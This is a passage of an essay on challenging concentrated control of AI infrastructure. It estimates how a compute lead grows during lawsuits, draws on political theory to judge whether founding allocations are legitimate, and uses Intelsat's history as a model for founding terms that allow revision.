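The cases below are efforts to change or limit control of an important industry or network. For Microsoft and Google, "effect" means the date a court entered its remedy, although Google then appealed.

| Challenge | Start | Effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US suit to break up Standard Oil | Nov 1906 | Dec 1911 | 61 |
| Renegotiation of Intelsat's founding terms | Feb 1969 | Feb 1973 | 48 |
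| US suit to break up AT&T | Nov 1974 | Jan 1984 | 110 |
| US suit against Microsoft | May 1998 | Nov 2002 | 54 |
| Governments' objections to US control of the internet's root zone | Dec 2003 | Oct 2016 | 154 |
| US suit against Google over search | Oct 2020 | Sep 2025 | 59 |

The median is 60 months, but the sample is only six cases, and the durations depend on the starting date chosen. The root zone took only 31 months if the count begins in March 2014, when the US government announced it would give up its role. The table also leaves out challenges that never took effect. The United States sued IBM in January 1969 and dropped the case in January 1982, after personal computers had begun to change the industry anyway.

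Officials can move much faster when they already have the power they need. The US Commerce Department published broad controls on chip exports to China on 7 October 2022, and the main restrictions applied within two weeks. Most objectors lack such power and must either persuade someone who has it or create it through a lawsuit, statute or treaty. Twelve months seems a reasonable, if optimistic, estimate for a challenge under existing powers, and sixty months for one fought by whoever controls the infrastructure.

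### How much a lead grows during a challenge

A holder's relative lead is its capacity divided by its nearest rival's. If this lead doubles every D months and a challenge takes L months, the lead at the end of the challenge is 2^(L/D) times what it was at the start.

| Doubling time of the relative lead | Growth during a 12-month challenge | Growth during a 60-month challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 times | 32,768 times |
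| 12 months | 2 times | 32 times |
| 36 months | 1.26 times | 3.2 times |

A lead that doubles every four months would grow 32,768-fold during a five-year lawsuit. Shortages of chips or electricity would stop such growth long before it reached that figure, but the lawsuit would still be hopeless. If the lead doubles every three years, it would grow about threefold during the same lawsuit, which may still be manageable.

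The relevant doubling time is that of the holder's lead over its rivals, which is easy to confuse with that of the holder's own capacity. AI capabilities and computing power have grown very quickly, but rivals have grown quickly too, and the lead grows only if the holder grows faster. Suppose a holder's capacity doubles every four months and its rival's every five. Over 60 months the holder's capacity grows 32,768-fold and the rival's 4,096-fold, so the lead, measured as the ratio between them, grows only eightfold. In general, if the holder's capacity doubles every *a* months and the rival's every *b*, the lead doubles every *ab*/(*b* − *a*) months, which here is 20. If both double every four months, the lead does not grow.

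The five hyperscalers are a rough real example. Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the ratio of their AI compute to the rest of the world's rose from about 1.7 to about 2.4. At that rate, the ratio would double roughly every three and a half years. That is slow enough for an ordinary lawsuit, but the calculation rests on two estimates and treats five competitors as a single holder.

The open-weight lag gives a weaker estimate. The average lag grew from three months to four between two periods centered about 21 months apart, which would imply a doubling time of a little over four years. Because both averages are rounded to whole months, the doubling time could be as short as two years, or the lag might not have grown at all. The lag also measures time rather than capacity. But together with the frequent changes in which model leads, such a steady lag is evidence against any company's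 lead having compounded quickly up to mid-2026.

An objector can turn these estimates into a deadline. If a remedy would work only until the holder's lead reached four times its present size, the objector would have two doubling times to finish. With a doubling time of 42 months, the deadline is 84 months away, so a five-year challenge must begin within two years. With a doubling time of 12 months, the deadline is 24 months away. A five-year challenge would have had to begin three years ago, but a one-year challenge can still succeed if it starts within a year.

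The limit of four is the least reliable number in this calculation. It depends on the remedy, and nobody has a good way to measure it. The cost of undoing a lead can also rise faster than the lead. In the earlier example based on Arthur's model, a lead three times as large cost about ten times as much to bring back within reach.

### Why the past may be a poor guide

These estimates come from a period when rivals could keep up. For the reasons given in the previous section, automated research could end that period if one company's AI systems improved their successors faster than anyone else's did. The public figures might not show this at first, because the company could reserve its best systems for its own research while the lead among released models kept changing every few weeks.

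An objector who had already filed a case would be badly placed if the lead began to grow faster before the court ruled. Suppose the relative lead is doubling every 42 months when a five-year challenge begins, but starts doubling every four months after two years. By the end, the lead would be about 760 times its original size, compared with 2.7 times if the pace had not changed. A court could limit the damage by restricting the holder's expansion during the case, but it would have to do so before deciding who was right.

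Turnover among models is also weak evidence about who controls the hardware. A new model can take the lead without any land, grid connection or supply contract changing hands, and the companies that own those things may rent facilities to both the old leader and the new one. Someone who objects to a model may therefore benefit from waiting, because alternatives keep appearing, but someone who objects to who owns the sites probably won't. A newcomer needs two to four years to open a site, and the existing owner can keep using its own for decades.

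Open-weight users can download a model about four months after a comparable closed one appears, but they are still at a disadvantage. Running a large model for millions of people requires data centres, which these users would mostly have to rent from those who control them now.

### Paying to keep a choice open

Nobody knows the doubling time with confidence, so it can be worth giving something up to postpone an irreversible decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) sets out the standard economic argument, using the example of wild land that someone could develop now or later. Development is permanent, and its benefits become clearer with time. A simple comparison of expected costs and benefits is biased towards building now, even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because it ignores what the decision-maker could learn by waiting. Economists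 call the value of being able to use that later information "quasi-option value".

Suppose a government can give one company permanent control of a national data centre. The deal has a 60% chance of turning out well, with a value to the public of 100, and a 40% chance of turning out badly, with a value of −80. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28, so the deal looks worthwhile.

The government could instead grant a licence that it can cancel after a year, once it has seen how the company behaves. The company demands better terms in return, which reduce the public's benefit by 15 whatever the outcome. If any harm in the first year is small, the public loses nothing more in a bad outcome, and the expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45. The right to cancel is worth 32, the expected loss it avoids, so the government should accept terms that reduce the public's benefit by up to 32.

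That value depends on the government learning something useful and being able to act on it. If its review catches only half of the bad cases, the right to cancel is worth 16, barely more than it costs. If the country comes to depend on the company so much within the year that it can't cancel in practice, the right is worth nothing, even if the licence states it clearly.

Refusing to build anything for a year is a different choice, and the public may lose more from it. If the public would lose benefits worth 40, waiting has an expected value of only 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20, and the permanent deal at 28 is better. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost the owner $543 million, which gives some sense of scale. If a delay cost the public the same amount, and permanent control by the wrong holder would cost it $5 billion, the delay would be worthwhile only if it made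 that outcome at least 11 percentage points less likely. The public's loss from a delay could be larger or smaller than the owner's.

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that undeveloped land would still be available later. A country that postpones its only large data centre might lose its place in the queue for electricity and its chips to another buyer, and foreign companies would extend their lead. When waiting also closes off choices, irreversibility alone is no longer a reason to wait, and an objector may do better to let construction begin under a licence that the government can realistically cancel.

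## Judging whether a founding allocation is legitimate

An objector who still has time to act also has to explain what is wrong with the holder. The explanation affects the remedy, since a company that broke a promise may owe damages, while one that never had a right to its position may have to give it up. A holder of power is legitimate if it has the right to exercise that power. People may obey an illegitimate holder out of fear or because they have no alternative.

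*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy differently, as a widespread belief among those subject to a power that its holder exercises it rightfully. Surveys can measure that belief, but it can be mistaken, and the holder of the power may have helped to produce it.

### Founders without authority

Political theorists have found it hard to explain how any political order could begin legitimately. A parliament gets its authority from a constitution, but the people who wrote the constitution could not have got theirs from it, because it did not yet exist. If they got it from an earlier constitution, the same problem arises for whoever wrote that one.

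Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that people should make the laws they live under. But he thought a population that has never had good laws would lack the judgement and public spirit to write them, because people acquire those qualities by living under good laws. His solution is a lawgiver who drafts the laws but has no power to command anyone and no right to enact them, which only a free vote of the people can do. Rousseau says that Lycurgus resigned the throne before giving his country its laws, and that most Greek towns entrusted the task to foreigners.

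Rousseau's lawgiver can't use force, and he can't rely on argument because people do not yet see the benefits of his laws, so Rousseau has him claim that the laws come from the gods. A fraud could make the same claim, and Rousseau's only answer is that a fraud's work will not last. That test doesn't help anyone who has to judge an arrangement when it is founded, and lock-in can make a bad arrangement last too.

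Two of his other remarks are easier to apply. Whoever drafts the rules should not govern under them, or they will write the rules to suit themselves. The timing of a founding is evidence about the founder, because usurpers choose or create moments of public terror to pass laws that people would reject in calmer times.

Stanger argues that only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful. She excludes AI companies, and also universities, because leading universities increasingly depend on those companies for computing power and research credits. She would give the job to libraries and other civic bodies. But she wants civil society to govern the system as well as found it, which Rousseau's rule would forbid. Nor has anyone authorised the libraries to write a constitution. Expiry dates partly make up for these problems. In her example, a local AI system shuts down after three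 years unless the board of the society that runs it votes to renew it.

The French clergyman Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès faced the problem in practice in 1789. The Estates-General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, was about to meet, and the two privileged orders wanted one vote per order, so that together they could always outvote the commoners. The assembly could not settle this fairly, because the dispute was about how it should vote. Sieyès distinguished constituted power, the power a body such as a parliament holds under a constitution, from constituent power, the power to make the constitution. He argued that constituent power belongs to the nation, which exists before any government and which no procedure can bind. The nation can therefore appoint special representatives to decide what the ordinary ones cannot.

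By the same reasoning, a developer's board should not decide how much power the developer ought to have, and a company should not decide what its own overseer may review. Sieyès's remedy is harder to apply. Kitus (2021), in *Legitimacy, Signature and Sovereignty in Derrida*, remarks that Sieyès essentially replaced the king's sovereignty with the nation's. But the people AI infrastructure affects live in almost every country, so they do not form a nation, and they have no way to appoint representatives.

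Hannah Arendt, in *On Revolution* (1963), agreed that people who meet to create a new government have no authority to do so. But she thought the American founders could create authority by making promises to one another. Bard HAC's *Arendt on the Declaration of Independence* (2013) explains that she cared about the words "we hold these truths to be self-evident" because "we hold" commits the signers to something, much as "I promise" does, while "these truths are self-evident" would only report a fact.

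A promise creates obligations only between the people who give and accept it. The signers of the Declaration of Independence made no promise to the people they enslaved. Contracts between AI developers, cloud companies and investors can likewise create a lasting order among the parties, but they don't give them authority over anyone else.

Jacques Derrida examined the word "we" in the Declaration of Independence in a lecture he gave in Virginia in 1976 for its bicentenary. The representatives signed in the name of a people, but that people did not exist as a body that could authorise them until they had signed. If the declaration succeeds, it will seem that the people had the right all along. Derrida thought nobody could decide whether the text described independence or created it, and that it worked partly because of this ambiguity. Its appeals to God and nature hide the signers' lack of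 prior authority. A company that claims to build AI on humanity's behalf is in a similar position, since humanity has never authorised it to do so.

In *Declarations of Independence* (1991), Honig judges that Derrida understood the problem better than Arendt, who dismissed those appeals to God and nature too easily. But she still finds in Arendt a workable idea of authority for modern democracies, in which people can resist the authority they live under. She later argued, in *Between Decision and Deliberation* (2007), that nobody can resolve, transcend or manage Rousseau's paradox. In a passage quoted in *Bonnie Honig on the Promises of the Paradox of Politics*, she explains why the paradox continues after the founders are gone: new citizens are born every day and others immigrate, and the existing laws have to make citizens of these people too, though they took no part in the founding.

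On Honig's view, no founders have proper authority, so an objector should worry less about that and more about whether people can still challenge what the founders set up. But if all founders lack proper authority, an objector can't use that lack to distinguish a republic from a tyranny, or one holder of AI infrastructure from another. The objector needs some further reason to think that one claim is better than its rivals.

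### Getting there first

A company might claim control because it built the infrastructure first, with its own money. John Locke argued in 1689 that people come to own unowned things by working on them, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick defended a weaker condition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), under which an owner must leave others no worse off than if the thing had remained free for all to use. Under this condition, someone who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it, because everyone else is as well off as before the drug existed.

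Model weights look more like the drug, since a rival with enough compute can train another model, while a region's last spare grid connection looks more like the water hole. A holding can also move from one category to the other. If a hospital gives up its old procedures to rely on a model and the developer then withdraws it, the hospital is worse off than if the model had never existed.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with no ownership. Suppose people share a resource and each gets 10 from it. One of them takes it over and runs it better, so the others now get 11, which meets Nozick's condition. But if they would each have got 15 by running it jointly, it's not clear why they should have to settle for 11.

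A defender of Nozick can reply that if imagining a better arrangement were enough to defeat a property title, no title would be safe and few people would build anything. That is a reasonable answer about property, but controlling AI infrastructure also involves deciding what other people can find out and what a business or government office will refuse them. Someone can own a machine without having the right to make those decisions.

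Objectors can also use Nozick's principle of rectification, which requires that, when someone has acquired a holding unjustly, the remedy should bring about roughly the distribution that would otherwise have existed. Nozick knew of no thorough account of how to work this out. For AI, the likely claimants include people whose writing developers used for training without permission. Taxpayers may have a claim too. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), the machine learning behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, although by 2022 industry released nearly all significant models. Rectification would probably give these groups money or a share of the benefits. It is harder to justify a transfer of control this way, since the company might still have built a slightly worse model if it had acted justly.

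### Agreement

Consent would be a better foundation, because people can't easily object to something they freely accepted. Investors, employees and customers sign contracts with AI companies. But a job applicant rejected by an employer's AI model has no contract with the developer, and neither does a town whose electricity becomes more expensive. Abiri cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argues that even when companies adopt fair procedures, their authority does not come from the consent of the people they govern.

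Some philosophers argue that people who stay in a country, or use its roads, have tacitly consented to its government. David Hume answered in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not accept the captain's authority by remaining there, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Stanger writes that people inside the AI companies' ecosystems have "no exit and no voice". That is too strong for customers, who can switch providers if they are willing to leave their history behind, but closer to the truth for job applicants, who have no say over which model an employer uses.

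If legitimacy required express consent, hardly any government would be legitimate, because most people never agreed to the state they were born into. Democratic states offer a vote as a substitute, which lets people help remove a government they never chose. AI companies offer outsiders nothing comparable, so the difficulty of getting everyone's consent is a better excuse for states than for companies.

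### Good results and fair procedure

Perhaps how a holder gained control matters less than how well it performs. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is justified when people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by relying on their own judgement. On this view, a company would have a serious claim to authority if it kept dangerous capabilities away from criminals more reliably than anyone else could.

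Abiri replies that good performance is not authorisation. A well-aligned system safely pursues the right objectives, but someone had to choose those objectives, and people can ask what right they had to do so. His main evidence is social media, which let many more people publish and organise but still faced a crisis of trust over why a few firms should set the rules. This shows that many people did not accept the platforms' power, but not that they were right to reject it. The moral point doesn't depend on this evidence, though, since even the best surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate.

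A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without permission in an emergency. Likewise, if the theft of a model's weights could kill thousands of people, it may be right to leave the weights with whoever can protect them, however that holder got them. But emergency authority should end with the emergency, and a holder who benefits from that authority should not decide when the emergency is over. Results also give a clearer reason to remove a holder than to install one. A company that cannot secure its weights has a poor claim to keep them, even if it acquired them honestly.

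People who disagree about who should have control might still agree on a fair way to choose. For example, a government could hold an open competition to run a national data centre, with published criteria and independent judges. The losing bidders would have little reason to complain. The public might still object, because someone chose the criteria and decided who could bid, and the same question of legitimacy applies to those decisions.

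Using power fairly does not establish who should have it. Abiri argues that Facebook's Oversight Board could help justify how the company moderated speech, but not how much power the company had over public debate. Stanger makes a similar objection to Demis Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for a US-led standards body that would test models before release. Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, modelled the body on the industry-funded regulator of American brokers. Stanger argues that even if a model passed every test, the public would still have no voice and no practical way to leave.

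Abiri proposes giving decisions about AI rules to institutions that a political community already treats as authoritative, such as a legislature, so that the decision procedure doesn't need to create its own authority. This is a good answer within a country that has trusted institutions, but no world legislature exists to do the same for people outside it.

### Remaining open to challenge

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) begins from the case of a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but he could whenever he liked, so the slave is not free. Pettit calls this domination. Preventing it requires something that forces those in power to take account of the interests of the people they affect. Elections help, but people must also be able to contest particular decisions. For that, decision-makers must give reasons that others can dispute, and people need a way to raise objections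 and a forum that will hear them impartially.

On Pettit's account, an AI company that has never abused its position still dominates people if nobody could stop it from doing so. Abiri also wants accessible challenges, impartial review, and remedies that correct a faulty rule as well as the individual decision. But he is concerned with whether the public will accept the company's power, while Pettit is concerned with whether anything checks it. An appeals process that changes nothing might satisfy the public for years, but it would not meet Pettit's standard.

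Pettit can answer the objection that openness to challenge would excuse even a thief who sets up an honest complaints office. He can say that a proper forum would hear the complaint that the goods are stolen and could order the thief to return them. A forum that can review an AI company's individual decisions, but not its right to make them, fails this test.

Contestability does not escape the paradox of founding, because the forum that hears challenges needs authority too. The paradox is less of a problem for contestability than for consent, since people can challenge a forum's membership and rules today, but nobody can go back and obtain the consent that was missing in 2020. The more serious weakness is that challenges take time and money, so a competitor with good lawyers may use them far more effectively than the people Pettit wants to protect.

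### How long a founding can bind

Even an arrangement that everyone accepted at the start will eventually govern people who had no part in it. Jefferson argued in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789) that no generation may bind the next. He thought the living may use the earth and what it produces, but may not burden it with debts that outlast them, because the dead have no rights over it.

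Jefferson then calculated how long a decision could last. He used a French mortality table to model a society with 23,994 births a year and a constant 348,417 people over 21. Half of those adults would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. By then, only half of the adult population would have been old enough to agree to a law when it was made. He concluded that every law and constitution expires at that point, and that enforcing it any longer is an act of force.

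Jefferson thought laws should expire even if later generations have the power to repeal them. Representation is unequal, factions take over assemblies, and bribery corrupts them, so a majority may be unable to repeal a law it opposes. He applied this principle to perpetual monopolies, and compared people who had bought old privileges to innocent buyers of something the seller had no right to sell. Any compensation they received would be a matter of generosity, which would alarm an investor in an AI company.

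Mortality tables are a poor guide to how long a founding arrangement for an AI service should last, because the service's users change mainly when new ones join. Under Jefferson's rule, the arrangement would lapse once the original users made up only half of the total. If the number of users doubled in a year and nobody left, the term would be one year. Jefferson did not propose applying his rule this way, and a new user, unlike a newborn citizen, can often decline to join. But for people who cannot decline, Jefferson's 19 years seems far too long by this calculation.

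In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison replied that the idea was a great one but did not fit the ordinary course of human affairs. He argued that a constitution that regularly lapsed would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage new factions, and risk leaving the country without a government. If other laws lapsed as well, most property rights would disappear. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and the uncertainty would discourage steady work while rewarding the shrewdest speculators.

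Madison also attacked Jefferson's premise. He argued that the living inherit the earth along with the improvements that earlier generations made, and that they owe something in return. A debt incurred to repel an invader benefits people not yet born, so it is fair for them to help repay it. But he thought they should not have to pay more than they had received.

A company that spent $10 billion on an AI data centre can reasonably ask the public to honour the terms on which it invested. Once it has recovered its money and earned a fair return, the benefits it provided no longer justify its control over how the data centre is used, although it may still own the building.

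Madison agreed with Jefferson that repeal, because it is so difficult, protects people from oppression less well than a regular chance to reject a law. But he feared that the same difficulties would prevent people from renewing good laws in time. The choice between relying on repeal and requiring regular renewal depends on whether it is worse for a bad arrangement to survive or for a good one to lapse. Jefferson's concern carries more weight where the holder of an allocation is becoming better able to block repeal, and Madison's where a lapse would deprive a hospital of a service it relies on.

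### Four founders compared

The cases below are simplified. A company bought chips, land and electricity at market prices and now sells access to its model. A charity raised donations to develop AI for the public good and then became a business that its investors control (OpenAI's history is the nearest real example). A state passed a law to take over a company's models and data centres, and paid compensation. A dozen rich countries built a shared facility under a treaty and decide among themselves who may use it.

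| Ground | Company | Former charity | State | Club of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First acquisition | Good for what it built, weaker for scarce sites | Doubtful, since donors gave for another purpose | Weak, since someone else built it | Good for what the members built |
| Consent | Investors, staff and customers | Investors; donors agreed to something else | Citizens, through elections | Member governments |
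| Good results | Depends on its record | Perhaps better than the charity could afford | Unproven | Unproven, but may reduce rivalry among members |
| Fair procedure | Nobody chose it to govern | Depends on who approved the change | Good if the legislature acted freely | Fair among members |
| Openness to challenge | Ordinary lawsuits, which rarely question its position | Weaker if the charity's public duties have lapsed | Courts and voters, but few options for foreigners | Members only |

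The company has a better claim than the state if building the infrastructure matters more than an elected legislature's decision, and a worse claim if the decision matters more. Compensation weakens the company's complaint because it leaves the owners with roughly what they had, but no payment by the company could give it the authority of a public vote.

That gives the state an advantage only if the vote was free and people can see what they authorised. If the legislature acted within days of a terrifying attack, Rousseau's warning about timing applies. Secrecy also weakens the state's advantage, because citizens can hardly contest rules they are not allowed to read. Stanger reports that the detailed rules for the US government's early access to new models circulated privately among a handful of companies in August 2026, and that the government will not publish them.

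Taking power from a company also does nothing by itself for people outside the electorate. Both Stanger and *Silicon Sovereigns* compare today's technology companies to the East India Company, a private firm that raised its own army and, as Stanger notes, collected taxes from millions of people. When the British Crown took over the company's rule of India in 1858, Indians still had no say in who governed them.

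The former charity is unusual because its founding may have wronged particular people, who gave money or work for a purpose it later abandoned. They have a claim even if the business is now safer and more useful than the charity would have been. So a user who cares about the model's quality and a donor who cares about the broken promise can reach opposite verdicts on the same facts. The new investors may be in the position of Jefferson's innocent buyers if the charity had no right to sell them control.

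The club of countries can claim the consent of more governments than the other founders can, but probably not of most governments. *Silicon Sovereigns* cites a United Nations study which found that the wealthy countries of the G7 took part in all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred countries took part in none. Calling a facility international also doesn't settle who controls it. Between the world wars, many plans for a global security force would have put individual countries' own armed services under an international flag.

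The grounds also suggest different remedies. Someone who objects to how a holder acquired its position can ask for restitution, which a court may be able to calculate. Someone who objects that there was no fair process can ask for a new one, but has to accept that the present holder might win it. Openness to challenge is the only ground that any of the four could largely satisfy without handing over control. This appeals to people who cannot agree whether a company, a state or an international body should be in charge, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks the holder stole what it controls.

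### Whether later acceptance can cure a bad start

Many states now regarded as legitimate began in conquest. If the descendants of the conquered accept the state, it seems wrong to hold its origins against it forever. Madison thought people could tacitly assent to established laws, and that their assent could be inferred if nobody expressly dissented. He doubted that civil society could survive without some such idea, because majority rule depends on a prior agreement to follow the majority.

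An AI company with a billion satisfied users could make the same argument. If those users accept its control, their acceptance may give it the authority it lacked at the start. But even sincere acceptance would not settle claims about the past. Suppose a developer used people's work without permission in 2022, and voters freely decided in 2030 to leave it in control. The vote might authorise its control from then on, but the majority can't waive other people's claims over the earlier use of their work.

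Rousseau allowed that general silence can imply the people's consent, but only if they are free to oppose what their rulers do. He also denied that giving in to force creates any duty to obey, since people yield to force out of necessity. If strength alone gave rulers a right, they would lose it as soon as people could safely disobey.

Acceptance is also weaker evidence of approval when refusing is difficult. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular user approves of the company, and knows that 95% of approving users stay with it. If leaving is easy and only 10% of disapproving users stay, seeing this user stay raises the chance of approval to about 90%. If switching is so difficult that 90% of disapproving users stay, the chance rises only to about 51%. If nobody can leave, it remains at 50%, no matter how many users the company has.

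A holder could instead ask people directly through surveys or votes, which would avoid some of the problem. A vote can count even where people cannot emigrate or change provider, provided a majority against the holder would have some effect. But AI systems increasingly affect what people read and which reasons they hear. Abiri notes that search engines already shape what people can plausibly come to know. If the public learns about a holder mainly through the holder's own systems, public approval is weak evidence that the holder deserves it.

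Kitus treats legitimacy as a demand that recurs after the founding, not one that a signature settles. For AI infrastructure, the public may be able to meaningfully refuse an allocation for only a limited period. A vote in 2027 might let people choose between several possible holders. If hospitals and benefits offices depended on one company by 2040, many people might vote to keep it for fear of losing those services. Their votes would give officials a good reason to keep the services running, but little guidance on who should control them.

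## Writing founding terms that allow revision

If voters are asked about an arrangement only after their hospitals depend on one company, they have little real choice. Founders can prevent this by agreeing at the start when others may revise the arrangement, who has to act, and what happens if nobody does. They are sometimes willing to do so because they can't yet tell who will gain, or because they need partners who would otherwise stay out.

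### What happens if nobody agrees

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. A review clause requires the parties to reconsider an arrangement at a set time, but the arrangement normally continues if they can't agree on a change. Suppose twelve countries have one vote each and need eight votes to decide anything. Any five of them can block a decision, which ends the arrangement under a sunset clause but preserves it under a review clause. A country that holds power and has four loyal allies is therefore safe under a review clause, but under a sunset clause the other seven could remove it by refusing to renew. Jefferson and Madison debated the same choice when they disagreed over whether laws should lapse.

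If the term is too short, the holder won't invest in anything that pays off slowly, but if it is too long, the members may come to depend on the holder so heavily that they renew its powers whatever it has done.

Governments often let a company build and run a road or canal for a fixed period, after which the asset reverts to the state. Egypt's concession for the Suez Canal was to last 99 years from the opening in 1869, but Egypt nationalised the canal in 1956, 12 years before the concession was due to end. A shorter term would suit a data centre, where the building and grid connection keep their value much longer than the chips. The contract would have to specify how new the chips must be at the handover, or the company would stop replacing them a few years before it. Reversion works badly for model weights, because a company that hands over a copy may still have its own.

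A buy-out option lets a public authority end the arrangement early at a price, or by a pricing formula, agreed in advance. Britain's Railway Regulation Act of 1844 gave the government an option to buy newly authorised railways after 21 years for 25 times their average annual profit over the previous three years. No government ever used it. Under that formula, a data centre that cost $10 billion to build and makes $2 billion a year in profit would cost $50 billion to buy. A price based on profits rises with the holder's market power, so the holders that the public most wants to replace are the most expensive to buy out. Paying what the holder spent, less depreciation, avoids this problem but doesn't reward the holder for building something people want.

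Founders can also cap the largest investor's votes, so that putting in more money doesn't always bring more control. The cap prevents that investor from outvoting all the other members, but it may not prevent it from blocking their proposals. An investor capped at 40% of the votes can still defeat any proposal that needs a two-thirds majority.

### Intelsat's interim agreement

Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, is the clearest case of founding terms that led the dominant party to give up control. In 1962 the US Congress created Comsat, a private company owned half by telephone carriers and half by the public, to set up a worldwide system with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also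 wanted to stop AT&T, which handled almost all American international calls, from building a private network that served only rich countries.

Governments signed an interim agreement in August 1964. Members owned the satellites jointly, with shares and votes in proportion to what they paid. Comsat managed the system.

The treaty's annex, printed in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States an initial share of 61.0%. Forethought puts it at 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but the national shares add up to 100% only with the annex's figure. Countries that joined later could take at most 17% in total, so the original members kept at least 83% of their starting shares. The American share therefore could not fall below 0.83 × 61 = 50.6%. Had it started at 60.1%,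 the minimum would have been 49.9%, and the other members could eventually have outvoted the United States on ordinary matters.

The United States could therefore pass ordinary decisions alone if enough other members attended. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and launches, needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so even with their support the Americans at first needed a European vote. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the 12.5 points required for some decisions about the first global system fell to 8.5, which those three countries could supply.

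Article IX of the agreement required the governing committee to recommend permanent terms by 1 January 1969, in a report that represented "all shades of opinion". The United States then had three months to convene a conference. The permanent terms had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect the money members had invested, and let every party contribute to general policy.

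The parties hoped to have permanent terms in force by 1970, but under Article XV the interim agreement would continue until a new agreement replaced it. The article provided for review but set no expiry date, and deadlock would have favoured the United States.

### How the terms changed

The deadline did make officials prepare. The United States submitted a position paper, *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967), more than a year before the committee's report was due. The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969 with delegates from 63 of the 68 members, according to COMSAT's *About 400 Delegates, Observers Attend INTELSAT Conference* (1969).

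In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985), Washburn, who later led the American delegation, said that its first chairman, Leonard Marks, had expected to finish in one meeting. The negotiations took 27 months. Delegates spent weeks on what Comsat would keep, how large the new secretariat should be, and whether regions could have their own satellites. A package of compromises from Japan and Australia broke the main deadlock in 1970, and the conference approved a text in May 1971. The new terms took effect in February 1973, after two-thirds of the members had accepted them.

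| | 1964 terms | 1973 terms |
|---|---|---|
| American vote | 61% at first, with a floor of 50.6% as members joined | Based on use of the system, up to 40% |
| Passing a substantive decision | The United States alone, or with allies on fourteen listed matters | At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three |
| Blocking a substantive decision | The United States alone | The United States with at least three other governors |
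| Management | Comsat, with no end date | Comsat for six more years, then Intelsat's own executive |
| Separate regional satellites | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

The voting rules come from *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), and the entry on blocking assumes that the American vote was at the 40% cap. Votes above the cap were split equally among the other governors, which helped small investors most. If the United States had been entitled to 52% on a board of twenty, each of the other nineteen would have gained about 0.6 points, a large increase for a governor who started with 2% but a small one for a governor who started with 10%.

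The handover of management had firmer deadlines than the 1964 review. The board had to begin a study within one year and report within four, and the members had to adopt a new structure within five. A director general would take office before Comsat's contract expired at the end of the sixth year. Comsat could still compete for technical work afterwards, but its right to manage the system would end in 1979 unless the members changed the treaty.

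COMSAT's *Accession, Supersession and Buy-Out Under the Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a draft paper for the American delegation, points out that the 1964 interim agreement also did not settle when new terms would take effect, or what would happen to members who declined to join under them. Members had to negotiate these questions alongside the new terms themselves, when each could already see which answers would suit it.

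### Why the United States gave way

The United States had agreed in 1964 to give up some control later. Forethought explains that the United States wanted a fast agreement and a strong say in the first decisions, especially the choice of geostationary satellites. These stay above one point on the equator and could serve developing countries with simpler ground stations. US negotiators expected Europe to have more bargaining power later, so they tried to make the interim period as long as possible. By the end of 1969, the satellites covered the globe and the decisions that mattered most to Washington had been made.

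Comsat also needed the other members, because a global network was of little use without their ground stations. By Washburn's count, membership grew from 69 to 79 countries during the talks. He credits Comsat's "forward-looking management" with recognising that change was inevitable. Washburn was not neutral, since he led the American side and had bought Comsat stock for his daughter, but the growth in membership supports his explanation. The United States also wanted to win friends through satellites, so it had little reason to hold 79 partners to terms they disliked.

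The United States gave up less than it seems by conceding on regional satellites, because Europe had no rocket of its own to launch them. The members' findings on whether a regional system would harm Intelsat were only recommendations. But in January 1971, *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* proposed promising American launches only for projects that won a two-thirds vote of the members, and treating a failure to reach two-thirds as a finding against the project. Johnson saw only "the remotest possibility" of a project winning that vote over American opposition, so a country without a rocket would still have needed American approval.

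Johnson had reason to be accommodating because President Nixon wanted European money for the space programme that would follow Apollo. France and Germany launched a regional satellite on an American rocket in 1974. Europe could not use its new right without American help until 1979, when it got its own launcher, Ariane.

Members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after competition from other satellites and fibre-optic cables had cut into its business. The satellite company SES bought it in 2025. ITSO, an intergovernmental body with 149 members, still monitors the company's obligations to the public. According to ITSO, members added a limited form of reversion in 2012. If the company goes bankrupt, gives up certain orbital frequency rights or uses them for other purposes, governments may reassign those rights only to an operator that accepts the same public obligations.

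### Two reviews that left the holders in place

When the United Nations was founded in 1945, smaller countries objected to giving the Security Council's five permanent members a veto. Article 109 of the UN Charter was partly a response to this objection. It required the General Assembly to consider calling a conference to review the Charter if none had met within ten years. The Assembly could call one by a simple majority with the support of any seven Council members, and no permanent member could veto the decision. In 1955 the Assembly agreed to hold a conference "at an appropriate time" and appointed a committee to work out when, but the conference has never been held.

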